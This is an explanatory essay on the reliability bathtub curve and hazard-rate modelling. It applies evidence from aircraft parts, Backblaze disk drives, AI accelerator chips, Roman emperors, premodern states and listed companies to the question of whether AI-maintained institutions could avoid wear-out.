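# The reliability bathtub curve and whether maintained AI systems can avoid wear-out

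## What is the bathtub curve, and what would count as wear-out in an institution?

The bathtub curve is a graph from reliability engineering, the study of how and when things break. It plots the failure rate of one kind of product against age. The rate starts high and drops as defective units fail, stays level for most of the product's life, and climbs again once materials wear out, so the line looks like a bathtub seen from the side. Engineers call the three stretches early failure (or infant mortality), random failure and wear-out. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards institute, traces the methods behind the curve, which are older than reliability engineering, to nineteenth-century insurers who had to set profitable rates for ships and lives.

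The same arithmetic applies to institutions. A court, a treaty or a currency union has a founding date and may have an end, and one can ask how its chance of ending changes with age. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue chosen values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. They leave mostly open how likely this is. Such an institution would be an AI-enforced arrangement, that is, a rule or a distribution of power that AI systems mainly maintain and enforce. If it had a wear-out phase, it would not last nearly that long.

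### Hazard, survival and shape

The hazard rate h(t) is the chance, per unit of time, that an item that has survived to age t fails in the next short interval. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which can change from one instant to the next. If 1,000 pumps start their thirteenth month and 5 fail during it, the hazard rate at that age is about 0.5% a month. The calculation leaves out pumps that failed earlier.

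The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard rate added up from age 0 to age t, or the area under the curve. It fixes the survival probability S(t):

S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

The exponential appears because surviving a long period means surviving each short piece of it in turn. The chance of surviving a piece of length dt is 1 − h dt. As the pieces get shorter, the product of these chances approaches e raised to minus the sum of the h dt terms, which is the cumulative hazard. At a cumulative hazard of 0.1, about 90% of the items are still working, and at 1, about 37% are.

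The usual formula for a hazard that changes with age is the Weibull hazard:

h(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1), which gives S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β)

Here η is a scale, the age by which 63% of the items have failed whatever the value of β. The shape β determines how the hazard changes with age. When β is below 1, the hazard falls; at β = 0.5, each doubling of age cuts it by about 30%. When β is 1, the hazard is constant, so an item that has run for a century is as likely to fail tomorrow as a new one. When β is above 1, the hazard rises; at β = 3, each doubling of age multiplies it by four. NIST gives the example of a fuel pump with β = 1.5 and η = 8,000 hours, used for 800 hours a year. After five years the cumulative hazard is (4,000/8,000)^1.5, or 0.354, and about 30% of the pumps have failed.

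A single Weibull hazard runs in one direction only, so it cannot make a bathtub. Carballo, Crespo Navas and Valdés (2026), in *Preventive Maintenance of a Two-Unit Priority Standby System with Repair*, define a bathtub-shaped hazard as one that decreases up to some age and increases after it. The simplest way to get one is addition. If several causes of failure act independently, an item has to survive all of them, so the survival probabilities multiply and the hazard rates add. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, uses such a sum for computer hardware in orbit:

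h(t) = h₀e^(−t/τ) + h_r + h_w(t/T)^k

The falling term represents early failure, the constant represents random failure, and the rising power of age represents wear-out. The Siler model of mortality, which demographers have had since 1979, has nearly the same form, with terms for immaturity, background risk and senescence. *Dual-Homotopy Framework for Constrained EM Algorithm* (2026) instead fits a mixture of three Weibull populations, with shape parameters below 1, equal to 1 and above 1. Each unit in the mixture belongs to a group that faces only one of the three risks, rather than facing all three as it does when the terms are summed.

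None of this proves that a given thing follows the curve. Rocchi (2025), in *Reliability science is like an edifice to be built up*, derives the bathtub from a separate assumption for each phase, and holds that exceptions refute the assumptions but not the curve. On this view, anyone who wants to apply the curve to a new kind of object must first show that the assumptions hold for it.

### A thousand river boards

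Suppose that a thousand valleys each set up a board, all in the same year, to divide a river's water between the towns along it. The example is invented and so are its numbers. Let the yearly hazard rate of a board's dissolution at age t be

h(t) = 0.08e^(−t/5) + 0.01 + 0.02(t/100)³

The falling term covers faults present at the founding, such as a charter with no rule for droughts or a town that signed without meaning to pay. Boards with such faults either fix them or collapse within a few years. The constant term covers shocks such as an invasion or an earthquake that moves the river, which are as likely to hit a 5-year-old board as a 150-year-old one. The rising term covers damage that accumulates. The boards keep granting exemptions until the shares on paper exceed the water in the river, and eventually nobody knows why a clause is there or dares to change it.

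| Age (years) | Hazard rate per year | Boards left of 1,000 | Boards left without the rising term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.1% | 640 | 640 |
| 30 | 1.1% | 495 | 497 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 150 | 247 |
| 150 | 7.8% | 12 | 150 |
| 200 | 17.0% | 0 | 91 |

Of a thousand boards, wear-out has eliminated two by age 30, too few for anyone with thirty years of records to detect. By age 200 none are left, whereas 91 would remain without wear-out.

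Wear-out here means a hazard that rises with age, which is narrower than the everyday idea of decline. If an invading army abolishes a 150-year-old board, the failure is random despite the board's age. If the climate dries and boards of every age begin to fail more often, that isn't wear-out either, because the increase comes from the period rather than the boards' age. A workable test is whether a board founded this year in the same valley would be safer than the old one.

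Obsolescence is harder to classify. Turyshev treats it as a competing hazard for computer hardware, which may still run perfectly when newer chips have made it uneconomic. He adds it at a constant rate, so in his model it does not make the hazard rise with age. A river board with a charter written for watermills could fare worse, because the charter may suit the valley less with every decade. If that makes dissolution more likely over time, the board is wearing out by the definition above, even though no part of it has decayed.

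### Populations, single cases and repairs

The figures in the table are proportions of a thousand boards, not the history of any one board. *Separating the signal from the noise* (2017), a study of death rates in old age, notes that researchers can estimate the population hazard but not the individual hazard. To measure one person's hazard, they would have to run the same life many times and record the age at death each time.

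The average hazard in a group can fall even when no member's hazard does. If half the boards face a constant hazard of 1% a year and the other half a constant 10%, the average starts at 5.5% and falls to 2.3% after twenty years. It falls because most of the fragile boards are gone, while the survivors are no safer than before. *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (2026), which deals with borrowers leaving a pool of loans, gives the exact rule that when each individual hazard is constant, the average falls at a rate equal to the variance of the hazards among the survivors. Patricio (2026), in *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy*, shows that this kind of selection can generate the whole falling part of the Siler curve. He adds that aggregate data cannot separate it from real improvement in each individual.

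Selection can also hide wear-out, which matters more for the question of permanence. *Rescheduled, not redefined* (2026), a paper on mortality at high ages, models each person's hazard as rising exponentially without limit. The population's hazard still levels off because the frail die first, leaving sturdier survivors. The failure rate among very old institutions could therefore be flat even if every one of them were wearing out.

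A single institution that covered the whole world would have no population of similar institutions from which to measure a failure rate, so its hazard rate could come only from a model. Forethought addresses this by imagining an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, and it calls an institution stable if that observer would give it a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. This defines stability but provides no data for estimating the hazard rate.

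A light bulb fails only once, but a bus can be repaired and break down again. NIST reserves the term "hazard rate" for the first failures of items that are not repaired, and uses "rate of occurrence of failures" for repairable systems like the bus. It adds that this second rate also often follows a bathtub curve. *An Integral Measure of Aging/Rejuvenation for Repairable and Non-repairable Systems* (2007) calls a repaired system ageing if its rate of failures increases and improving if the rate decreases.

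Confusing the two kinds of item leads to mistakes. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, notes that Ascher and Feingold, in their 1984 book on repairable systems, criticized reliability researchers for ignoring the difference. Suppose one river board goes through crises at intervals of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 years, and another has the same intervals in reverse order. An analyst who pools the intervals and ignores their order finds an average of 30 years for both, although the first board is deteriorating and the second is improving. How a system ages also depends on whether each repair makes it as good as new or only as good as it was just before it failed.

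An institution may survive many crises, such as scandals, bankruptcies or lost wars, much as a bus can be repaired after each breakdown. But it can cease to exist only once, like a bulb burning out. The rate of crises and the hazard of ending are therefore separate quantities, and surviving many crises is weak evidence about the hazard of ending.

### Which event is the failure?

NIST leaves it to the engineer and the customer to define failure. They will seldom disagree about a pump, but the definition chosen for an institution can change whether we conclude that it wears out.

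Suppose that in a board's 60th year, the largest town takes control and rewrites the shares in its own favour, but keeps the old name and seal. In year 90 the board stops sending inspectors, and each town draws what it likes. In year 140 a parliament abolishes the board. The board lasted 60 years if failure means a change of content under the same name, 90 if it means that enforcement stops, and 140 if it means that the arrangement ends. Someone who wants to avoid all three failures faces all three hazards at once, and if the hazards are independent, the total hazard rate is the sum of the three.

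The choice of what counts as failure matters most once every part has been replaced. After two centuries, the valley has new officials, new gauges and a fresh copy of the charter. These replacements do no harm if the only concern is whether the board still exists, and they may well be why it does. But whether the original shares have survived depends on how faithfully each clerk copied the text and each official passed on the customs for reading it. Small departures can add up with age, so the turnover that lowers the hazard of the board ending may raise the hazard of its rules changing.

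Engineers can check a pump's replacement part against the maker's drawing. An institution often has no such external standard, because the people who interpret its rule are among the parts that get replaced. An AI-enforced arrangement would have the same problem, since its operators would replace the chips and, eventually, the models that run on them. Keeping the same name and legal title for a million years would not show that the newest model still applied the original rule.

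However, an institution's content can change without the institution failing. According to Forethought, an institution can be stable against some influences and open to others. For instance, it might resist everything except certain people's decisions. If the river charter lets the towns vote on new shares, changing the shares by vote is part of how the arrangement is meant to work. But someone has to write down the permitted changes beforehand, because otherwise a defender of the board can describe any outcome as survival.

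### How low the hazard would have to be

At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, half of all arrangements fail within 69 years (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.01), and about one in 22,000 lasts 1,000 years. If each of the three kinds of failure carried its own 1% annual hazard, half would fail within 23 years.

A 90% chance of lasting a million years requires a cumulative hazard of no more than 0.105 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.9) over the whole period. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 10 million a year. For a trillion years, it would be about 1 in 10 trillion a year.

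The limit applies to the cumulative hazard, so a short period of high risk can use up nearly all of it. A decade at 1% a year adds 0.1, as does a century at 0.1% a year. The river boards' early failures alone add 0.4, enough to destroy a third of them. A new arrangement with early failures on that scale can't have a 90% chance of surviving, and a 90% figure could apply only to arrangements that had survived the early period.

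Even a very slow rise in the hazard rate would eventually break the limit. Suppose an arrangement starts at the required 1 in 10 million a year and its hazard rate doubles every thousand years. The rate would rise by only about 7% a century, from a level already too low for anyone to observe, yet the arrangement would use up the risk allowed for the whole million years in about 9,400 years.

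## Do machines, including the hardware AI runs on, follow the curve?

Most kinds of machine parts do not follow the bathtub curve over the ages at which engineers have observed them. A large mixed population can have a bathtub-shaped hazard rate even when few of its members do. The fullest recent evidence comes from disk drives in commercial data centres. The chips that now train AI models are too new for anyone to have seen how they fail late in life.

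### Aircraft and submarines

Airlines used to overhaul aircraft parts at fixed ages because they assumed that everything wears out. SUBMEPP's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, an undated paper from the US Navy office that plans submarine maintenance, traces the change in thinking to 1961, when a joint task force of the US aviation regulator and the airlines reported that overhaul intervals and reliability were not necessarily connected.

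Stan Nowlan and Howard Heap, two engineers at United Airlines, published the best-known evidence in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* in 1978. They sorted aircraft components by how their hazard rate changed with age and found six patterns. According to *Failure probability curves*, an article from the lubrication engineers' society STLE, the percentages of components in each pattern are based on data from 1968, so they describe 1960s airliners.

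| Pattern | Hazard rate as the item ages | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| A, bathtub | Falls, stays roughly level, then climbs steeply | 4% |
| B, wear-out | Level or gently rising, then climbs steeply | 2% |
| C, fatigue | Rises slowly, with no clear start to wear-out | 5% |
| D, initial break-in | Low when new, rises quickly to a constant level | 7% |
| E, random | Constant | 14% |
| F, infant mortality | Falls, then constant or rising very slowly | 68% |

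Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy* gives the separate shares but wrongly calls them shares of failures. Nowlan and Heap counted kinds of item, as STLE says, so the 4% does not measure how many breakdowns came from parts with a bathtub curve.

Only the first three patterns, which cover 11% of items, show wear-out, meaning a hazard that keeps rising with age. The two patterns that end in a steep rise occurred mostly in simple items such as tyres, brake pads and structural parts. Complex items, which can fail in many ways, seldom had an age at which failures began to cluster.

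Two features of the study limit what it implies about permanence. Nowlan and Heap measured age from manufacture or from the last overhaul or repair, so their curves describe parts between workshop visits, not the whole life of an aircraft. And pattern F, by far the largest group, includes items whose hazard rises very slowly. Airlines could ignore such a rise over a few thousand flying hours, but it could be fatal to something meant to last a million years.

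NASA (2008), in its maintenance guide for facilities, draws on Nowlan and Heap to argue against replacing parts by age alone. It also describes a test in which thirty identical ball bearings ran until each failed from fatigue. Their lives varied so widely that NASA concludes no replacement schedule would be effective. However, widely varying lifetimes do not imply a constant hazard. If lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with a shape of 1.5, the hazard rises throughout life, yet the longest-lived tenth of items last at least about eight times as long as the shortest-lived tenth.

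Results also depend on the environment and on what happens before the record starts. SUBMEPP compares three studies, from United Airlines, from Broberg in 1973 and from the US Navy in 1982, and finds that 3–4% of the equipment in them followed the bathtub curve. But 20% of the Navy's equipment had an identifiable wear-out period, against roughly 10% in general, which SUBMEPP attributes partly to corrosion at sea. Most of the Navy's equipment also had no infant mortality, which SUBMEPP attributes to thorough testing before service, so the early failures happened before the record started.

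### Half a million disk drives

Backblaze, a cloud storage company, has published a daily record of every drive in its fleet since April 2013. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026), a draft that has not been peer reviewed, analysed 504,624 of these drives, from 99 models. Together the drives ran for 2.0 million years, and 31,881 failed. A drive counts as failed if Backblaze removed it because it had stopped working or seemed about to.

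Many drives were already in service when the record began, so Amer and Long took each drive's age from its counter of operating hours and counted the drive as at risk only from the age at which it first appeared in the record. A drive that left without failing counted as a survivor up to its last day. The last column of the table is failures divided by drive-years.

| Age | Drive-years observed | Failures | Failures per 100 drive-years |
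|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | 367 | 107 | 29.2 |
| Days 4–30 | 24,347 | 539 | 2.2 |
| Days 31–91 | 73,664 | 860 | 1.2 |
| Day 92 to 1 year | 332,479 | 3,275 | 1.0 |
| 1–2 years | 413,511 | 5,458 | 1.3 |
| 2–3 years | 347,730 | 5,314 | 1.5 |
| 3–4 years | 273,785 | 4,643 | 1.7 |
| 4–5 years | 217,375 | 4,041 | 1.9 |
| 5–6 years | 140,262 | 3,224 | 2.3 |
| 6–7 years | 79,850 | 2,195 | 2.7 |
| 7–8 years | 56,866 | 1,455 | 2.6 |
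| 8–9 years | 34,432 | 632 | 1.8 |
| 9–10 years | 8,211 | 138 | 1.7 |
| Over 10 years | 147 | 0 | 0 |

The failure rate falls and then rises, as in a bathtub curve, but the bottom is hardly flat. The rate is lowest between three months and a year, then climbs until about age seven. Amer and Long described the whole fleet with two Weibull terms, one falling and one rising. When they allowed a third term, the fitting procedure shrank it to nothing, so the data did not support a separate phase of random failure.

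The rise is also gentle. After allowing for differences between drive models, Amer and Long estimate the shape of the wear-out term at 1.57, so its hazard grows by about half with each doubling of age. Simulations of storage systems have often used a fixed bathtub curve whose three terms have shapes of 0.5, 1 and 3, and the hazard of the last term quadruples with each doubling of age. At age five, the fixed curve gives a hazard of about 4.4% a year, while the drives in the record failed at about 2%. Overall, it predicted 2.4 times the failures that occurred and fitted the pooled data far worse than a constant hazard did.

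The apparent recovery of old drives in the last rows of the table may only reflect which drives Backblaze kept. Backblaze retires drives in batches, usually many of one model on the same day, and such batches account for 116,957 of the 120,377 drives that left without a recorded failure. If it tends to retire the worst models early, which Amer and Long could not rule out, the drives that reach age nine come from the better models. Replacing drives before they fail may also hide wear-out. When Amer and Long ran a deliberately severe test that counted every removed drive that had ever reported a warning sign as a failure, the estimated hazard at age ten rose from 3.1% to 10.0% a year.

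### One fleet, many curves

The shape of the fleet's curve matters less for predicting failures than which drive models are in the fleet. Amer and Long fitted their statistical models to data up to the end of one year and predicted the next, repeating this for nine forecasts. They scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the failure counts that followed. Allowing for differences between drive models improved the score about 4.3 times as much as replacing a single Weibull with a two-term curve. Among drive models with at least 500 drive-years, the worst had about 95 times the hazard of the best at the same age, although that gap is not typical.

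Models differ in how their failure rates change with age, as well as in how high those rates are. Amer and Long fitted a separate Weibull distribution to each of the 21 models with at least 300 failures, and the shape parameters ranged from 0.57 to 4.04. So some models' hazard falls over the recorded ages, while others' rises faster than the textbook wear-out term. A single age curve, scaled up or down for each model, fitted only about half of the large models well. Several of the others ran for years with few failures and then failed at a sharply higher rate.

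Even a sharp rise in failures may not be due to ageing alone. Backblaze reported losing 2.7% of its Seagate ST3000DM001 drives in 2012, 5.4% in 2013 and 47.2% in 2014. Because these drives had entered service over about a year, Amer and Long could compare drives of the same age on different dates. Drives between one and two years old failed at 6 per 100 drive-years in the spring of 2013 and at 61 in the summer of 2014. Something had happened to the model in the meantime, but the record contains no firmware versions or batch numbers that would identify it. Age also mattered, since in that same summer the rate was 32 for drives under a year old and 178 for those over two. An analyst with a single batch of drives could not have separated the effect of age from that of date.

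Earlier studies of drives had also questioned the bathtub curve. In 2007, Schroeder and Gibson examined about 100,000 drives at supercomputing and internet sites. According to Amer and Long's summary, replacement rates rose steadily instead of leveling off after the first year, and early wear-out mattered more than infant mortality. Later writers often quote a Weibull shape of 0.7 to 0.8 from that work, which appears to imply a falling hazard. That figure describes the intervals between replacements in a whole system, where a new drive replaces each failed one, rather than the lifetimes of individual drives, so it is compatible with the rising replacement rates.

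Backblaze has changed how it describes its drive failures. In 2013 it reported three successive failure rates that formed a bathtub curve. By 2021 it saw almost no left side to the curve, and in 2025 it wrote that it had really only seen variation from model to model. It also noted that the curve assumes identical devices, independent failures and a constant environment. A working data centre meets none of these conditions for long, because its operator keeps buying new models and drives of the same model tend to have high failure rates in the same years.

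### What the falling first phase means

The average hazard of a mixed population can fall at the start of the curve because its fragile members drop out, as the previous section showed, even if no individual machine becomes safer. Amer and Long regard this as one reason why a pooled fleet appears to have infant mortality.

Mixing weak and sound devices can produce an entire bathtub curve. Suppose that 3% of new devices are weak and fail at a constant hazard of 200% a year, which gives them an average life of six months. The other 97% are sound but wear out, with a hazard of 0.5% a year multiplied by their age in years. No individual device becomes less likely to fail as it ages, yet the population's hazard starts at 6% a year, drops to 1.3% after one year and 1.1% after two, and climbs back to 2.5% after five. After two years nearly all the weak devices have failed, so the later rise comes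 from the sound ones wearing out.

This is why manufacturers use burn-in, running new products for a while before sale so that the weak ones fail in the factory. Burn-in improves the batch that the customer receives, but it doesn't improve any single device and uses up some of its life. Someone with only one device, or one world government, can't benefit from the falling phase unless faults in it are found and fixed.

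Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003), in *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, raise a different objection to the first phase. They argue that a practical product's hazard function is unlikely to decrease near age zero, and they urge great care in using a bathtub curve to justify burn-in. A physical reason to take this seriously is that a defect generally needs time to cause damage. A cracked solder joint, for example, has to heat and cool repeatedly before it breaks. In that case the hazard would start low, rise to an early peak and then fall.

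Amer and Long make the opposite assumption, because their curve includes a Weibull term with a shape below 1, whose hazard is infinite at age zero. Their data can't show which assumption is right, because they have only one row per drive per day. The hazard is clearly much higher in the first three days than in the rest of the month, but its peak could be in the first minute or on the second day. Klutke and colleagues' objection therefore applies to the very start of the curve, not to the later decline.

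Mixtures also complicate the other end of the curve. In the distribution that best fitted Backblaze's pooled fleet, 28% of drives wear out and the other 72% have a slowly falling hazard. A version in which every drive faces both early failure and wear-out fitted almost as well. Because failures cluster so strongly, Amer and Long do not think the difference in fit is enough to choose between the two, and they explain much of the variation by drive model instead. The two versions differ on whether most drives wear out at all, and the pooled fleet's age curve could not settle this even with half a million drives.

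### Beyond the ages on record

Only 2% of the operating time in Backblaze's record comes from drives more than eight years old, so any estimate of survival to fifteen years is an extrapolation. Amer and Long show how widely reasonable extrapolations can differ.

The effect of a drive's age is hard to separate from that of the calendar date, because operators tend to buy each model within a year or two, so drives of the same model are nearly the same age on any given date. One fit has gentle ageing, with a shape parameter of 1.57, and no trend over calendar time. Another has steeper ageing, with a shape parameter of 1.93, offset by a fleet-wide failure rate that falls by 13% a year. Amer and Long could not clearly distinguish the two fits' predictions of overall failure levels up to three years ahead.

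Under the gentle account, a new drive of one 12-terabyte Seagate model has a 61% chance of surviving fifteen years. Under the steeper account, the chance is 79% if the yearly improvement never stops and 52% if there is no further downward trend. Across the eight models that Amer and Long compared, the survival estimates from these scenarios never differed by more than 3.9 points at five years.

If the improvement does go on for ever, it has a stranger consequence. The ageing term multiplies a power of age by a factor that shrinks exponentially:

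h(a) ∝ a^0.93 × e^(−0.134a)

Here a is the drive's age in years. The power term dominates at first, so the hazard rises until about age seven. The exponential term then dominates, and the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough for the cumulative hazard to approach a finite limit, which means a drive has a positive chance of never failing. For a drive with the reference hazard that enters service in 2026, the median estimate of this chance is 67%, with a range from 0 to 91%.

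Amer and Long treat this as a sensitivity scenario, not a forecast. The fleet's improvement took place before 2020, and the interval for the yearly trend includes zero. A system needs a finite cumulative hazard to have some chance of lasting forever. The model produced one from thirteen years of records on ordinary disk drives only because it extended a trend indefinitely.

### How chips age

The accelerators that train and run AI models are chips built for large amounts of parallel arithmetic. Unlike disk drives, they have no motor or moving arm, but the metal and insulation inside them deteriorate with use.

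One mechanism is electromigration. Electrons flowing through a very thin wire knock metal atoms along in the direction of the flow. Over years this can open a gap that breaks the wire, or pile up metal that touches the next one. Engineers estimate the average time to failure with Black's equation:

MTTF = A × j^(−n) × e^(E/kT)

Here j is the current density, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A, n and the activation energy E depend on the material and the design. If n is 2, doubling the current density cuts the expected life to a quarter. If E is 0.9 electronvolts, a typical value for copper wiring, running at 90°C instead of 70°C cuts the expected life to about a fifth.

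Transistors degrade as well. The voltage that switches a transistor on gradually traps electric charge in and around its thin insulating layer, so the transistor needs a higher voltage to switch and responds more slowly. Some of this reverses when the voltage is off. Fast electrons can also lodge in the layer or damage it, and over time enough defects may line up to form a conducting path through it. This damage accumulates, so a chip's hazard should rise if it runs long enough under constant conditions.

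Designers allow for this by running chips somewhat slower than a new chip could run, or at a higher voltage than it would need. This margin means a chip can degrade for years without visible effect. When the margin runs out, the first symptom may be an occasional wrong answer from a chip that otherwise works normally.

### What operators have seen in AI hardware

The published counts of accelerator failures cover large fleets over short periods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta's Llama team attributed 148 of these to faulty accelerators and another 72 to the accelerators' memory. If each of the 148 involved a different chip, the annual failure rate was about 6%, compared with 1.6% for Backblaze's drives. The comparison is loose because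 a fault that stops a training run may not permanently disable the chip.

These counts are not broken down by age, and 54 days would be too short to show much about ageing. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so no one can have records much longer than four years. For Backblaze's drives, four years of records would have shown the early fall in failure rates and part of the later rise, but not how steep the rise becomes.

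*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov and colleagues, 2020) provides a longer record for an older generation of chips. It covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation, collected over about six years from a scientific supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs. The study found that reliability depended strongly on how well the cooling system removed heat from each GPU. This fits the physics of chip ageing, but a curve from one machine may therefore not apply to another with different cooling, let alone to newer chips.

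Silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong result without raising an error, is harder to count because operators discover it only by checking the answers. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang et al., 2023) reports tests of more than a million general-purpose processors at Alibaba, which found the fault in about 3.6 out of every 10,000. Meta attributed 6 of the 419 interruptions in its training run to silent data corruption. These figures are lower limits because they include only detected cases. They also don't show how the hazard rate changes with age, which would require testing the same chips repeatedly over many years.

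Long records of this kind may remain rare, because operators often have reasons to replace chips before they are old. Turyshev includes such replacements in his model of a one-megawatt data centre in orbit. Using assumed failure rates and upgrade intervals of 3 to 15 years, he estimates about 70 replacements a year for random or life-limited failures and 323 to 349 for planned upgrades. If operators on the ground follow a similar schedule, they will retire most chips before anyone learns when those chips would have worn out.

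## Do institutions show the three phases?

Operators have only a few years of records on AI chips, but historians have dates for states that began and ended over the past five thousand years. Several researchers have applied the methods of reliability engineering to similar data, with different results. Premodern states became more likely to end over their first two centuries. Listed companies vanish at about the same rate at any age, and the risk to Roman emperors fell, rose and fell again. None of these curves is a complete bathtub. They differ partly because the studies defined beginnings and ends differently.

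### Sixty-nine emperors

In the most literal test, a 2019 paper, Joseph Saleh, an aerospace engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, treated Roman emperors as machine parts and counted a violent death as a failure. He studied the 69 emperors of the unified empire, from Augustus to Theodosius, of whom 43 died by murder, suicide or battle. An emperor who died of natural causes counted as a survivor up to that day, like a disk drive retired in working order. Saleh compared the odds to Russian roulette with four bullets in the revolver, according to Live Science's *Roman Emperors Were More Likely Than Gladiators to Die Gruesome Deaths*.

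Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, re-analysed the data and give Saleh's fitted formula for the chance of avoiding a violent death through t years of rule:

S(t) = 0.876 exp(−(t/12.8)^0.618) + 0.124 exp(−(t/14.8)^13.4)

The first term has a shape below 1, so its hazard falls with time on the throne. The second has a very high shape, which concentrates its deaths in a few years around the fifteenth. Together they give an emperor a 16% chance of dying violently in his first year and 9% in his second. The risk then declines for several years, as Courthouse News also reports, and is nearly level at about 4% a year from the eighth year to the eleventh. Up to that point, the risk follows the bathtub curve. It then climbs to 14% in the fifteenth year but is back to 4% by the eighteenth, whereas in true wear-out it would have kept climbing.

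The late rise also depends on very few people. The second term carries 12.4% of the weight, or about nine of the 69 emperors. Saleh suggested that the rise might reflect a kind of obsolescence, in which an emperor's abilities increasingly failed to match the demands of changing circumstances. He also cautioned that ancient sources are often inconsistent and can differ on how an emperor died.

Ramos and colleagues preferred a power law whose exponent changes at year 13. In their model, the hazard falls until then, jumps, and falls again, and about a quarter of emperors would never have died violently however long they ruled. The jump is sudden partly because of the formula. Between change points, a power law makes the hazard proportional to 1/t, so it can only fall, and any increase has to appear as a jump. When Ramos and colleagues added the Byzantine emperors, bringing the total to 175 rulers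 up to 1453, the better of the two models they compared needed four change points.

They also found that western emperors who inherited the throne tended to last longer than those who came to power in other ways. The risk may therefore have fallen early partly because the more vulnerable rulers were quickly removed.

An emperor is part of an institution. The empire lost 43 emperors to violence in about four centuries, and each time someone took over the office. Saleh's curve describes how long emperors lasted, so it doesn't show whether the empire itself was ageing.

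### Hundreds of states

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer and colleagues (2023) analyzed the lifespans of 324 premodern states from the Mortality of States (MOROS) dataset, which co-author Luke Kemp assembled. They repeated the analysis on 291 polities from Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. Kemp explains the reasoning in a BBC essay, which the Bangladesh Post also ran as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). If states do not age, their hazard is constant and their lifespans follow an exponential distribution. In both datasets, the hazard rose over roughly the first two centuries and then stayed high.

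States therefore age differently from people. According to Washington State University, where one of the co-authors works, a person's risk of dying doubles about every six to seven years, so few people live past 100. The hazard for states stops rising, which allowed a few to last for millennia. The pattern was similar in premodern Europe, the early civilisations of the Americas and China. It also held without dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families die out or quarrel over the succession.

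Kemp acknowledges that the dates are uncertain. The Byzantine Empire could have ended in 1453, when Constantinople fell, in 1204, when crusaders sacked it, or in the seventh century, when the empire lost much of its territory to the caliphates. The earliest and latest of these dates are about eight hundred years apart, four times as long as the rise the study found. To allow for such disputes, the team used both upper and lower estimates for when each state began and ended.

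The definition of an ending is equally broad. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) says an entry may have ended in the collapse of a whole society, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Pooling these is like counting a bus's changes of driver together with its engine failures. Kemp says separating real collapse from elite replacement is a task for later versions.

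Kemp built MOROS partly from Seshat, so the agreement between the two datasets is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent samples would be. MOROS also includes only states whose institutions could function without relying on a ruler's charisma, so a kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might never have qualified. The dataset could therefore omit the collapses that would make up an early-failure phase, much as the US Navy's records omit the faults that testing removes before equipment enters service.

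### Flat curves

Samuel Arbesman had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. According to Kemp, Arbesman analysed 42 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found a constant hazard. The small sample may explain much of the difference. With 42 complete lifespans, the standard error of a fitted Weibull shape is about 12%. If the true shape were 1.2, the hazard would grow by 15% with each doubling of age, but a sample of this size would fail to distinguish it from a constant hazard more than half the time. Arbesman's result is therefore good evidence that the hazard for ancient empires did not rise steeply with age, but only weak evidence against a gentle rise.

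Some writers expect the hazard to fall. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting societal collapse, describes Nassim Taleb's idea that human projects and even civilisations age in reverse, becoming more robust in proportion to how long they have lasted. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties that found a power-law distribution, which would also imply a falling hazard if it describes lifespans. That fits poorly with the claim by Scheffer's team that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years, and 22 cases are hardly enough to tell which is right. Even if institutions do age in reverse, there is little reason to expect them to be permanent. If an institution's expected remaining life always equals its present age, one that has lasted 200 years has about a 1 in 25 million chance of reaching a million years.

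Companies provide a much larger sample. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 25,000 firms listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a firm as born when it first reported sales in the database and as dead when it stopped reporting them. The hazard was roughly constant in every business sector, and about half the firms disappeared within a decade. Estimates of this half-life ranged from 7 years, using only firms that had already died, to 12 years, including survivors.

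Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of these deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8%, so most were not failures in the everyday sense. Daepp and colleagues separated mergers from other endings and found a nearly constant hazard for both, at slightly different levels. The flat curve is therefore not simply the sum of a falling risk and a rising one.

A constant hazard fits the youngest and oldest firms poorly. Fewer firms died in their first years on the market than it predicts, perhaps because a company that sells shares to the public has already survived its start-up phase and has just raised money. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 100 million companies all faced a hazard of 10% a year, about 4,500 would reach age 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are centuries old, and the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi lasted from 578 to 2006,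 so some firms must have had a far lower hazard than the average listed company.

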